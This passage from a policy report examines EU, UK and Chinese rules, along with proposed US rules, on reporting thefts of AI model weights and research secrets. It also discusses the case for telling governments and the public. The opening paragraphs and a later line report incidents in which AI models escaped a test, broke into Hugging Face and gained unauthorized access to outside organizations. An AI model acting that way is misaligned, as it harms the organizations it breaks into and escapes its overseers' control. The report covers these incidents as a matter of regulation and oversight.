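Enforcement has begun with cases in which AI models attacked other companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI, over the Hugging Face break-in, and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered these insufficient. Her account relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner,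 said in October, without naming the companies, that the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Office would not have had this power to question OpenAI in 2023.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. However, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May, in part by trying to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. It also had not reported an episode in which its agents turned a German-language website into an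 improvised message board. Euractiv noted that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report, and inferred that OpenAI might be interpreting the duty narrowly.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One possible reason is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If the unreleased model had been the only one to escape from the Hugging Face test, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply. Lawyers quoted in Constantin's article make that argument about testing in general.

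The exemption matters even more for theft, because a developer's best model is often unreleased, and a thief would find it at least as attractive as the models already on sale. If the exemption applies, the company has no duty under the AI Act to report the theft of such a model, even if somebody later dies. Signatories to the Code, however, accept that they should manage risks along a model's entire lifecycle, including development before release. The AI Office's first cases may depend partly on whether the Act itself supports that position.

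### The NIS2 directive

The NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, is the EU law that most clearly covers stolen secrets, though it is not about AI. It sets cybersecurity duties for companies in sectors such as energy, health, banking and digital infrastructure. According to the compliance guide by Standard Intelligence, a company must report a "significant incident" with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within one month. An incident under NIS2 is any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, and the data need not be personal.

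The directive's list of covered businesses does not include AI developers, so a developer is covered only if it fits another category. The most likely one is cloud computing provider, which the directive describes as giving customers on-demand remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources. A company that sells access to its models over the internet arguably does that, and the preamble treats software delivered as a service as a form of cloud computing. A developer that only trains models and licenses them to others would probably not qualify as a cloud provider. The list also includes commercial research organizations, a category that might cover some AI laboratories. Businesses with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover of no more than €10 million are mostly exempt.

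Under the directive itself, an incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption of the company's services, severe financial loss, or considerable damage to other people. It is difficult to apply this test to stolen weights because the company can go on selling the model, and nobody can calculate within a day the value of the advantage it has lost over competitors.

For cloud providers and several other digital businesses, however, a Commission implementing regulation of October 2024 specifies which incidents are significant. An incident qualifies if it could cause a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5 percent of annual turnover, whichever is lower. It also qualifies if it has caused, or could cause, the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets. Under this second criterion, the company does not have to estimate the loss, wait for anybody to be hurt or judge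 what a thief might do. Unreleased weights, private source code and research secrets can be trade secrets under EU law, which uses almost the same test as American law.

This is the closest any of the laws covered so far comes to requiring companies to report the theft of AI secrets. It would very probably apply to a European company that offered its models as a cloud service and lost its training recipes to a hacker. Whether it would apply to an American developer is less certain, for two reasons.

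NIS2 covers foreign cloud providers that offer services in the EU, and requires those without an establishment there to appoint a representative. But American AI companies often serve European customers through a local subsidiary, while the parent owns the secrets. The regulation refers to the trade secrets "of the relevant entity". If that entity is the subsidiary, the parent could argue that the thieves took nothing belonging to the subsidiary. No court has ruled on this, and an authority might answer that a group cannot avoid the rule by keeping its secrets in a different company.

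The other difficulty is that NIS2 is a directive, so it binds companies only through national laws. Member states had until October 2024 to pass these laws, but in May 2025 the Commission was still pressing 19 states that had not fully done so, including Ireland, where OpenAI opened its first EU office. NIS2 could not have applied to the forum hack, which happened more than a year before that deadline.

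The same rules help a developer whose weights are stolen from a cloud provider. The provider must report a suspected malicious act that compromises the confidentiality of data stored as part of its service, and must tell customers where appropriate. California's breach law does not require the provider to warn the developer of such a theft.

Companies send NIS2 reports to the national cybersecurity authority or its incident response team. The authority can inform the public, or require the company to do so, if disclosure is necessary to prevent or deal with the incident or is otherwise in the public interest.

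### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before NIS2 and still uses 2018 regulations that implemented the earlier directive. They cover operators of essential services, such as power and water companies, and three kinds of digital business: online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services. A digital business must tell the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, within 72 hours of becoming aware of an incident that substantially affects its service. Copying weights does not interrupt the service, so an AI company that qualified as a cloud provider would usually not have to report the theft.

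The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update these regulations. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists a House of Lords text dated June 17, 2026, after the Commons had dealt with the bill. Most of the new duties will take effect only when ministers make further regulations, so passing the bill will not by itself start the deadlines.

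The bill extends the 2018 regulations to data centers, companies that manage other organizations' IT, and businesses that control large electrical loads. TLT's *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that companies in scope will have to make an initial report within 24 hours and a full one within 72. Reports will also go to the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, which has the expertise to recognize a foreign state's hackers. Companies will have to report incidents that are likely to have a significant effect, whereas the 2018 regulations require a report only after the effect has occurred.

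The bill has no separate category for AI developers. A developer could still be covered if it sold a cloud service or ran a large data center, or if a regulator designated it as a critical supplier because essential services depended on its models. Even then, the test of an incident's seriousness focuses mainly on the service and the people who rely on it, so it fits a hospital system outage much better than the copying of a file. The bill also lacks NIS2's separate criterion for stolen trade secrets.

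The UK's well-regarded AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release, but it depends on developers' cooperation. The drafters of the EU Code noted in 2025 that the institute had no regulation to enforce, so a company whose weights were stolen could tell the institute but would not have to.

### China

China's main reporting rules are the national measures on cybersecurity incidents that the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data, issued in September 2025. They took effect on November 1. The measures apply to "network operators", which under Chinese law include network owners, network managers and companies that provide services over networks, so they cover any AI company operating in China. They generally do not cover American laboratories that do not offer their services there.

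China's measures sort incidents into four grades, using criteria in an annex, and an operator must report anything above the lowest. An incident is reportable if, for example, it leaks the personal data of more than a million people or causes a direct economic loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The criterion most relevant to stolen weights and research secrets is the loss or theft of "important data" that poses a relatively serious threat to national security and social stability.

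China requires the theft of non-personal data to be reported if the data counts as "important data." Chinese law defines this category by the harm a leak could cause, including direct danger to national security, the economy or public health. Sector regulators are supposed to draw up catalogs of important data, and companies identify what they hold. A 2024 national standard lists data bearing on the country's scientific and technological strength or its international competitiveness, and mentions source code, technical designs, important parameters and experimental data. That description comes close to covering model weights and research secrets.

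Not every AI company's secrets count as important data. Most Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their models, but an unreleased model from a leading laboratory is a much stronger candidate, especially if it has military or intelligence uses. Whether a smaller company's secrets qualify depends on its regulator's catalog and the company's own assessment. A threat to national security is a further condition, and a company might reasonably doubt that a domestic competitor copying its training recipe would meet it.

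China's deadlines are the shortest discussed here. An ordinary company has four hours to inform the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. An operator of critical information infrastructure has one hour to tell its sector regulator and the police. Anyone who cannot establish the cause or consequences in time can send the basic facts and add the rest later. A company that took reasonable precautions and reported properly may receive a lighter penalty or none. Concealing an incident with serious consequences brings a heavier penalty. The government should therefore learn of a serious theft almost at once, but the measures do not require the company to announce it to the public.

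### Who would receive the report

The table shows what each regime would require if thieves copied a developer's secrets and took no personal data.

| Regime | Stolen weights | Stolen research secrets | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Reportable if one of the Act's four harms follows; the Code's five-day rule may go further, but its wording is disputed | Not reportable in practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
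| EU NIS2 directive | Reportable as a trade secret if the developer is a cloud provider or similar digital business | Same | National cybersecurity authority or incident response team |
| UK regulations of 2018 | Not reportable unless the service suffers substantially | Same | Information Commissioner's Office for digital businesses |
| UK bill | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Sector regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre |
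| China's 2025 measures | Reportable if they are important data and the theft threatens national security, or if direct losses are large enough | Same | Provincial cyberspace office; sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure |

In the EU, the report may go to a national cybersecurity authority, which knows how hackers break into networks but has no particular reason to know what the model can do. The AI Office is better able to interpret the report because it receives developers' risk assessments and can judge how dangerous a particular model would be without its safeguards. NIS2, which predates the AI Act, does not require the authority to pass the report on to the AI Office.

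## Should governments be told?

When thieves take weights or research secrets from an American AI company, the company usually decides whether to tell any authority. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced a bill in 2026 to change this for the most capable models. According to his office's announcement, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, developers would have to report theft of model weights, or unauthorized access to them, to the Commerce Department. The announcement mentions no requirement that somebody be hurt first. Its main argument is that the United States has "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong".

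The case for a duty to tell governments depends on what a government, once told, could do that the company cannot or will not do itself. That varies with what the thief took.

### Harm to people outside the company

A stolen model can do a great deal of damage that its owner doesn't have to pay for. RAND (2024) made this point in a report on protecting model weights, which drew on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its network) and computing power to run it without restrictions. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND estimated that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that price, $1,000 would buy about 150 million words from a model of GPT-4's generation, while training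 GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

After the theft, the company can keep selling its model, while the people the thief attacks may never have heard of the company. If its managers call the authorities, the company pays legal fees and faces awkward questions about its security, but strangers get most of the benefit. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore report too rarely. RAND did not propose a reporting duty because government action was outside the scope of its study. But it warned that when a developer's responsibility extends beyond its own finances, one security team's idiosyncratic view could have much wider consequences.

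Arnold and Llerena argue that an industry able to harm others should have to report serious events, especially when the government knows far less about the technology than the companies do. They want companies to have to report model theft even if it has caused no harm.

In 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that a stolen model would do much damage. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in the Times story about the OpenAI hack, reprinted in The Star, that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society in someone else's hands. Models have improved greatly since then. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 American business groups told Congress in November that advanced AI can find and exploit software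 flaws "at machine speed".

An agency that learned of the theft could ask the company what the model can do once somebody removes its safeguards, and warn hospitals or power companies about the attacks the model is best at. Investigators looking into a series of unusually skilled attacks would also know that a stolen model might be behind them. The agency could not get the weights back, since the thief can make any number of copies.

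This help is useful only until another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because criminals then have little need for the stolen one. A report to the government is therefore most useful in the first months after a theft, when state laws on frontier AI usually don't require one because nobody has been hurt yet.

The argument is much weaker for research secrets, which are of little use to a criminal gang without a data center. The case for reporting the theft of these secrets depends mostly on competition between states.

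### Finding out who did it

OpenAI decided not to call the FBI in 2023 partly because it believed the hacker was a private individual. RAND's study gives reasons to distrust such judgments. Most intruders with advanced skills and ample resources go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. An intelligence agency may therefore recognize an intruder's methods from cases the company could not know about.

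RAND's experts largely agreed about what ordinary hackers can do but disagreed much more about what states can do. A company deciding whether a state was behind an intrusion is therefore making the kind of judgment that specialists disagree about most.

Even a company with a very large security team can miss an intrusion that a government notices. In June 2023 the State Department spotted unusual activity in its email accounts, which Microsoft hosted, and alerted the company. Microsoft then found that hackers based in China had been reading the mail of officials at several agencies. The department noticed the hackers as a customer checking its own logs, so the case is weak evidence of what intelligence agencies know.

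Agencies will often tell the company nothing new about the intruder. They may not have encountered the intruder before, or they may withhold what they know to protect a source. But asking carries little risk, because the company can send the FBI the network addresses and tools the intruder used without revealing any research. If the FBI doesn't recognize them, the company can still rely on its own assessment.

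### Warning other developers

A method that worked against one AI company may work against its competitors. RAND explains that developing a new way to break in can be expensive, but that a state that already has one can reuse it at little extra cost. Each use also risks exposing the method. If a victim reports it, other companies can fix the same weakness, and the attacker loses a method that might have worked for years.

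Google disclosed Operation Aurora, one of RAND's examples, in January 2010. It announced that hackers operating from China had stolen some of its intellectual property and targeted at least 20 other large companies. It said it was notifying those companies and working with the American authorities. Only a few of the companies, including Adobe, publicly confirmed that they had been targets.

No law required Google to warn the others, which suggests that companies sometimes do this voluntarily. But an AI developer may not want its competitors to know that its training recipe was stolen. An agency could pass on a warning without naming the victim, although with so few leading developers, the others might guess. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to send such warnings to vulnerable companies.

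The benefit of reporting depends on whether the agency has the staff to act on the reports, and a law that created only a duty to report would not give CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, those people. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange information about hackers. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said that CISA had issued fewer alerts over the past year, and blamed lower staffing and funding. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues that governments should build the capacity to track and neutralize threats from AI systems.

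### Export controls and competition with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, made the best-known argument about the theft of research secrets. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published that June, he wrote that AI laboratories were making the discoveries that would lead to AGI and failing to protect them from China. A stolen discovery can substitute for a great deal of computing power, because better methods achieve the same result with fewer chips. He thought companies could not withstand a determined state without government help. His main remedy was much tighter security rather than a reporting duty, but his argument also gives governments a reason to want to know what has already leaked.

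A Chinese company that releases a model as good as the best American one may have made the necessary discoveries itself, smuggled in restricted chips, trained its model on the answers of an American one (distillation), or stolen the research. Stricter checks on chip exports would help against smuggling but not theft. If American companies kept thefts secret, officials could easily blame the wrong cause and tighten the wrong controls.

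The government already treats the copying of American models as a national security matter. *Scaling Securely*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, refers to White House action on distillation and to a proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026. Distillation copies a model through its ordinary answers, so an official who knew only about break-ins would miss it.

A company's reports would also miss research secrets that people carried out in their memory, and officials might wrongly take a lack of reports to mean that nothing had leaked. News of a theft could improve export policy, but it could also worsen the race if it convinced officials that China was about to catch up and that American companies should therefore spend less time on safety testing.

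These problems make this argument weaker than the one about harm to outsiders, but it is the main reason for a notification duty to cover research secrets.

### Objections to a duty

Government agencies can leak secrets or be hacked. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. In early 2024 hackers got into two CISA systems, one of which held chemical plants' security plans, although the agency found no evidence that the hackers had copied the data.

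A useful report need not contain anything very valuable. A company can tell an agency that somebody copied its training code without enclosing the code. The most sensitive part is usually the description of how the intruder got in, which another hacker could use until the company fixes the flaw. Other developers also need that description, preferably before the same intruder reaches them. Leaving it out of the first report would protect the victim but leave them exposed, so the agency needs a secure way to receive it. Several American bills include confidentiality rules, but these can't guarantee that hackers won't break into the agency.

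Some companies may also distrust the government that receives the report. RAND warns that it is much harder for a company to protect its weights in a country whose intelligence services have a history of operating domestically. An American developer may be reluctant to tell a European authority about a theft before it tells Washington. Arnold and Llerena see an advantage in the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission share confidential information with other countries under an agreement, but a company that wants to limit who learns of its loss may see this as a reason to report less.

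Companies also fear that a report will be used against them in court, because it is a dated admission that their security failed. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 partly addresses this fear. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists the act's main protections, including an exemption from public records requests, limits on liability for sharing, and a rule that sharing does not waive legal privileges. The act also restricts regulators from using the shared information against a company's lawful activities. It does not protect a company from a lawsuit over the theft itself, so an investor could still argue that the company had been careless.

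A company may worry more about what the government will do to its business. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, the federal government used export control powers in 2026 to take an Anthropic model offline after a claim that its safeguards could be bypassed. The firm writes that this happened without a formal process or prior notice to customers. That case did not involve a theft, but a developer could reasonably fear similar treatment if it reported one.

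Even if reports are confidential, companies may still fear that agencies will use them to take action against the company. A law could forbid this, but then officials might learn that criminals have a dangerous model and be unable to require even basic security improvements. It seems more sensible to stop agencies from punishing a company merely for reporting, while leaving them free to deal with the danger the report reveals.

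A duty to report can also penalize companies that monitor well, because they discover more thefts and have to report them, while a company that keeps poor logs can truthfully say it knows of none. Arnold and Llerena discuss the same problem with risk assessments. If a company must report only what an assessment finds, and no law sets minimum standards for the assessment, the company has a reason to do it badly or not at all. They recommend minimum standards and suggest that companies could anonymize and combine some reports.

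Minimum standards would work reasonably well for weights, which RAND notes take up terabytes for leading models. A law could require developers to monitor large transfers, and a company that failed to do so could not plead ignorance. Such a rule would do little for research secrets.

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, argues that broad definitions could produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones, and that vague definitions lead companies to report inconsistently. It also argues that companies need time to investigate before they can say what caused an incident, and that agencies need people who can respond. The Forum's members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, would be subject to the duty and so have an interest in a narrow one,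 but these concerns are sensible.

Concerns about governments receiving too many reports apply much less to stolen weights than to AI incidents in general, because few companies train the most capable models. Even if each developer reported several thefts a year, one official could read all the reports. A duty covering every unauthorized look at a research document could produce far more, since companies might have to report any employee who opened the wrong folder.

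Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a short notice for many kinds of events and a detailed account only for the most serious. In urgent cases, companies could send the details later, as the EU already allows. That would largely meet the Forum's objection about time.

### What voluntary channels have achieved

A legal duty would add little if companies already told governments about serious thefts, but nobody knows how often they do. A company that hides a theft from the police is also unlikely to mention it in a survey, and some victims never discover the theft. Court cases are also a poor guide, because they include only thefts that prosecutors or the owners decided to pursue.

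RAND's interviews are the nearest thing to evidence, but they concern attacks that never became public, and governments may still have been told about those. The experts knew about the attacks, so victims may have reported them in confidence, or agencies may have found them on their own. The interviews also covered attacks by states in general, not only thefts of trade secrets.

Google said it quickly referred Linwei Ding's case to law enforcement after finding that he had been copying its files, but OpenAI did not report the hack of its forum. One possible reason is that Google had a named employee whom prosecutors could charge, while OpenAI's hacker was an outsider whom it did not consider dangerous. Companies may go to the police when they want someone punished, but not when the main benefit would be a warning to others. Two cases cannot establish such a pattern, but it would fit companies'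 incentives.

Any company can call the FBI, and the government can keep an investigation secret for a long time. But the FBI doesn't publish figures on how often AI companies call it.

Some developers have promised to inform governments about events other than theft. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) noted that Anthropic had promised to notify a relevant American authority if one of its models required stronger protections than ASL-2, the second of its safety levels. Google had a similar commitment for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. Both promises depend on what a model can do, so a theft would not trigger them. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no such commitment from OpenAI.

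### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The most specific arrangement among AI companies is the information-sharing agreement that all the Forum's members signed in March 2025. It covers ways of defeating a model's safeguards, dangerous capabilities, and threats, including attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model. A member that found an intruder could send the others details of the attack. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, and the Forum has set up legal and technical measures to protect intellectual property and prevent antitrust violations.

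Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members have shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. The Forum did not say how many exchanges took place or describe any intrusion. A member could also describe an attack method without admitting that the attack had succeeded.

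The agreement does not require companies to tell a government. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments, and it planned to extend the arrangement to other frontier developers. xAI, for example, was not a member. The agreement can help companies protect themselves, but it does not protect a hospital that a thief might attack with a stolen model, unless a member or the Forum decides to warn someone outside the Forum.

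The Forum also warns that members might share less if joining a discussion created a legal duty to report. A legislature could avoid this by requiring only the victim to report the theft, whether or not it had told the other members.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gives companies a legal basis for telling the government and each other about threats, but sharing is voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025). The act covers "cyber threat indicators", such as signs of an attack or a method of defeating security controls. Its definition includes descriptions of the information an intruder took, so a company could use the law to report stolen weights, or it could describe only the attack. The protection from lawsuits generally applies to information sent to the federal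 government through the Department of Homeland Security's system, so a company that calls an FBI agent instead may not have the same protection.

The law originally expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since relied on short extensions, with gaps between them. The current extension ends on December 11, 2026. The 35 business groups want a ten-year extension, which is in the House version of the annual defense bill but not the Senate's. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security committee, has refused to support a long extension without new limits on government pressure over online speech.

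Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in information sharing under the short extensions, although the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from joining. He thought the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but wanted Congress to add attacks such as distillation to them. His remarks concern cybersecurity companies that already share information regularly, so they do not show how an AI developer would behave after losing its most valuable model.

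### Proposals for more voluntary reporting

Policy groups and legislators have also proposed new voluntary reporting channels. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) suggested a national hub to which AI developers and whistleblowers could report failures, dangerous capabilities and security breaches. A 2026 bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set up a voluntary program and a national database for AI flaws (House Science Committee Republicans, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*). Both could help companies learn from common failures, and people might use them more readily if reporting carried no penalties.

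Voluntary reports are less suited to a theft that a company wants to hide. Arnold and Llerena point out that voluntary disclosure exposes the more open companies to greater scrutiny than their less cooperative competitors, which gives each company a reason to wait for the others. A duty that applied to every company would reduce that disadvantage. In a statement that LawAI published after a discussion of AI agents escaping their controls, Arnold concluded that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". He was talking about containment failures, where outsiders had direct evidence of what companies left out, and there is no comparable record for stolen weights.

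The latest international commitment is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026. Its text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits signatories in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They "recognize the value" of aligning their definitions of incidents and sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI and important warning signs. That could include a theft of weights before anyone is harmed. But they agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help, so a company that kept a theft secret would not clearly break the commitment.

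*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. It counts six countries and ten companies among the signatories, but the Dutch government's list has nine of each and includes the United Kingdom and Japan. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports that the declaration remains open to new signatories, which may explain part of the difference. The signatories also promised secure channels for whistleblowers, who could tell a government about a theft even if the company had decided not to.

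## Should the public be told?

A government that learns of a theft can warn hospitals or look for the intruder without telling the public, so people who want companies to announce thefts rely on three other main arguments. Outsiders could check whether a company keeps its security promises. Customers, investors and employees could make better decisions about the company. Voters could debate a powerful technology with more of the facts.

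People can't protect themselves from the theft of a model the way they can cancel a card when a thief has its number. They also hardly react to news of a breach that doesn't clearly concern them. This is a good argument against sending everybody a warning, but a weaker one against the three reasons above, which depend on what people do as customers, shareholders and voters and not on whether they can protect themselves from the thief.

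### What people could do with the news

Large developers publish frameworks describing how they protect their weights, but outsiders have little way of knowing whether the protection works. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders, complaining that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into whether AI companies follow their own commitments on security and safety (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding federal standards and independent audits, not for announcements of thefts. But a theft is one of the few events that test a promise about security, and a company that can keep one secret doesn't have to explain why its protection failed.

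A theft doesn't prove that a company broke its promises, since a determined state can get past good defenses. A regulator with a detailed report would be much better able than a newspaper reader to judge whether the company broke them. Publicity adds a check on the regulator, which might otherwise do nothing, and it matters most where no regulator receives a report.

Customers seem unlikely to punish a company for a theft of weights. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, found no fall in a retailer's revenue after a data breach, and ordinary customers have even less reason to leave after a theft of weights because their own data is safe. But businesses that have built products on the stolen model could be attacked. A thief can experiment on a private copy to find inputs that make the model ignore its instructions, then try them on every product that uses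 the same model. If told of the theft, these businesses could switch models or limit what their AI agents are allowed to do, although the developer could warn them privately instead of telling the public.

Investors have an interest in being told because managers may otherwise profit from knowing first. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers tended to trade on undisclosed cyberattacks when disclosure was largely left to their discretion, and were less likely to when state law clearly required them to report. Employees of AI companies often hold shares too. OpenAI told its staff about the forum hack in 2023, but people considering a job there would not have heard about it.

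The strongest reason for telling the public is that disclosure would inform the debate about AI, and a confidential report would not. Supporters of closed models argue that keeping weights private keeps dangerous abilities away from criminals. If thieves regularly obtain those weights, privacy protects people less than this argument assumes. Nobody can judge how much it protects them without knowing how often thefts happen.

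The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 illustrates how much a single disclosure can set off. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that within days many AI companies signed an open letter urging the U.S. government not to ban models with published weights. Dozens of companies, led by Nvidia, then formed an alliance to develop open-source AI tools for defending networks. Companies with a commercial interest in open models dominated this part of the debate, but it could not have happened if the incident had stayed secret.

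### Google's announcement in 2010

Google's disclosure of Operation Aurora is the best-known example of a company announcing a theft of its own secrets without being obliged to. Google's *A new approach to China*, published on January 12, 2010, said the company had discovered the attack in mid-December, but did not specify what the hackers took or how they got in. It added that they seemed to be after the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists.

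Google called its disclosure of the attack an "unusual step" and cited the security and human rights implications, along with a wider debate about freedom of speech. In the same statement, it said it would stop censoring its search results in China, even if that meant closing its Chinese site. Only a few lines of the statement covered the theft, and Google might well have said nothing if the hackers had wanted only its source code.

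Few of the other targeted companies followed Google's example. Three days later, Claburn (2010) reported in *Other Targets In Google Cyber Attack Surface* that Adobe and the web host Rackspace had come forward, and that Symantec and Juniper Networks had acknowledged being targets. The Washington Post had also named Dow Chemical and Northrop Grumman, and other reports named Yahoo. Northrop Grumman declined to comment, and Dow and Yahoo did not respond. In February, Stamos (2010) wrote in *“Aurora” Response Recommendations* that Google had notified more than 30 companies and that hackers might have targeted over a hundred.

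The publicity had some practical benefits. Two days after Google's announcement, Microsoft acknowledged that the hackers had used a flaw in its Internet Explorer browser and published a security advisory, which helped companies that had never heard from Google. Microsoft could have done this without knowing the names of any victims, so the benefit came more from disclosing the flaw than from Google's admission. Early explanations of the attack were unreliable. One security company blamed malicious PDF attachments, then withdrew the claim after Microsoft's announcement.

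Google's account was also incomplete. Datamation later covered reports that the attack was a counterespionage effort to find out whom the American authorities were watching. Google had not mentioned this in January 2010. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, used the attack in a speech as a story about "how we got it wrong", and Google wrote in *In Madrid, a pitch for “open security”* that the attack taught it the value of transparency. Google sells security services, so it has a commercial reason to tell the story this way, but it has never suggested that it regrets disclosing the attack.

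### When listed companies stay silent

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) measured how often companies hide attacks and which attacks they hide. The study covers 276 attacks on 156 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it or at about the same time. In 47 cases, the company had known for at least two days and said nothing until an outsider found out. In the other 86, the company treated the attack as immaterial after it became known. The table compares the first two groups, with share price changes adjusted for the movement of the whole market.

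| | Company disclosed the attack | Company withheld it until outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 143 | 47 |
| Share price change by three days after the news | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Share price change by a month after the news | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Average severity, from 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |
| Average number of stock analysts following the company | 14.1 | 9.9 |
| Companies in high-tech industries | 22% | 9% |

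The researchers conclude that companies disclose milder attacks and hide more serious ones. Share prices are consistent with this, but investors may also have been punishing companies for hiding the attacks. The researchers tried to separate the two effects and still found that companies withheld the worse attacks. Their severity index shows a smaller gap, which is only weakly significant. The study also includes only the hidden attacks that somebody eventually discovered.

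They then estimated when a manager would choose to disclose an attack. If a company discloses, its shares fall by the damage the attack did. If it says nothing, investors mark the shares down by the chance that it is hiding an attack multiplied by the average damage of a hidden attack. With an average hidden loss of 3.56 percent, if investors think there is a 10 percent chance, silence lowers the share price by about 0.36 percent, so a manager would hide any attack that did more damage than that. At a 40 percent chance, silence lowers the price by about 1.4 percent, so the manager would disclose any attack that did less damage than that.

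To estimate how likely investors think an attack is when managers disclose one, the researchers assumed that losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a manager would admit to. The largest loss is then twice the average, or 1.44 percent, and dividing it by 3.56 percent gives about 40 percent. So managers tend to disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40 percent chance that one has happened. If part of the 3.56 percent is a penalty for secrecy, the true chance is higher.

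This estimate comes mostly from thefts of information such as card numbers and passwords, which made up about three-quarters of the sample. The researchers grouped thefts of intellectual property with attacks that interrupt a company's services, so they have no separate result for stolen secrets. By the same reasoning, though, companies would probably hide a theft of weights more often. Card companies notice fraud on stolen cards, and hackers sometimes publish stolen passwords, but investors would have no reason to suspect a theft if the thief ran the stolen model privately. High-tech companies were more likely than others to disclose, however, perhaps because they faced more lawsuits or investigated faster.

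Companies that stay silent usually argue that an attack was immaterial. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, the same researchers' 2018 CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of their study, suggests that the true reason is probably fear of lawsuits, which follow disclosure almost automatically.

The study predates the SEC's current rule on material incidents. Bell's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026) found that companies now disclose breaches far sooner after discovering them. The first filings are shorter and less specific than before, but share prices react to them more strongly than to breach news from other channels, even for attacks of similar severity. According to IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025), companies described the material impact of fewer than 10 percent of the incidents they disclosed to the SEC. Mandatory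 disclosure therefore seems to inform the public quickly but with little detail.

General descriptions of security are less useful than news of incidents. The SEC also requires companies to describe their cybersecurity management every year, and Haapamäki and Sihvonen (2026), in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, examined 3,440 of these descriptions from 2024. Investors and analysts barely reacted to them, and a company's past incidents had no effect on how long or specific its description was. State laws on frontier AI require similar documents, called frameworks, so there is reason to doubt that these will tell the public much about how well a company protects its weights.

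### Whether publicity improves security

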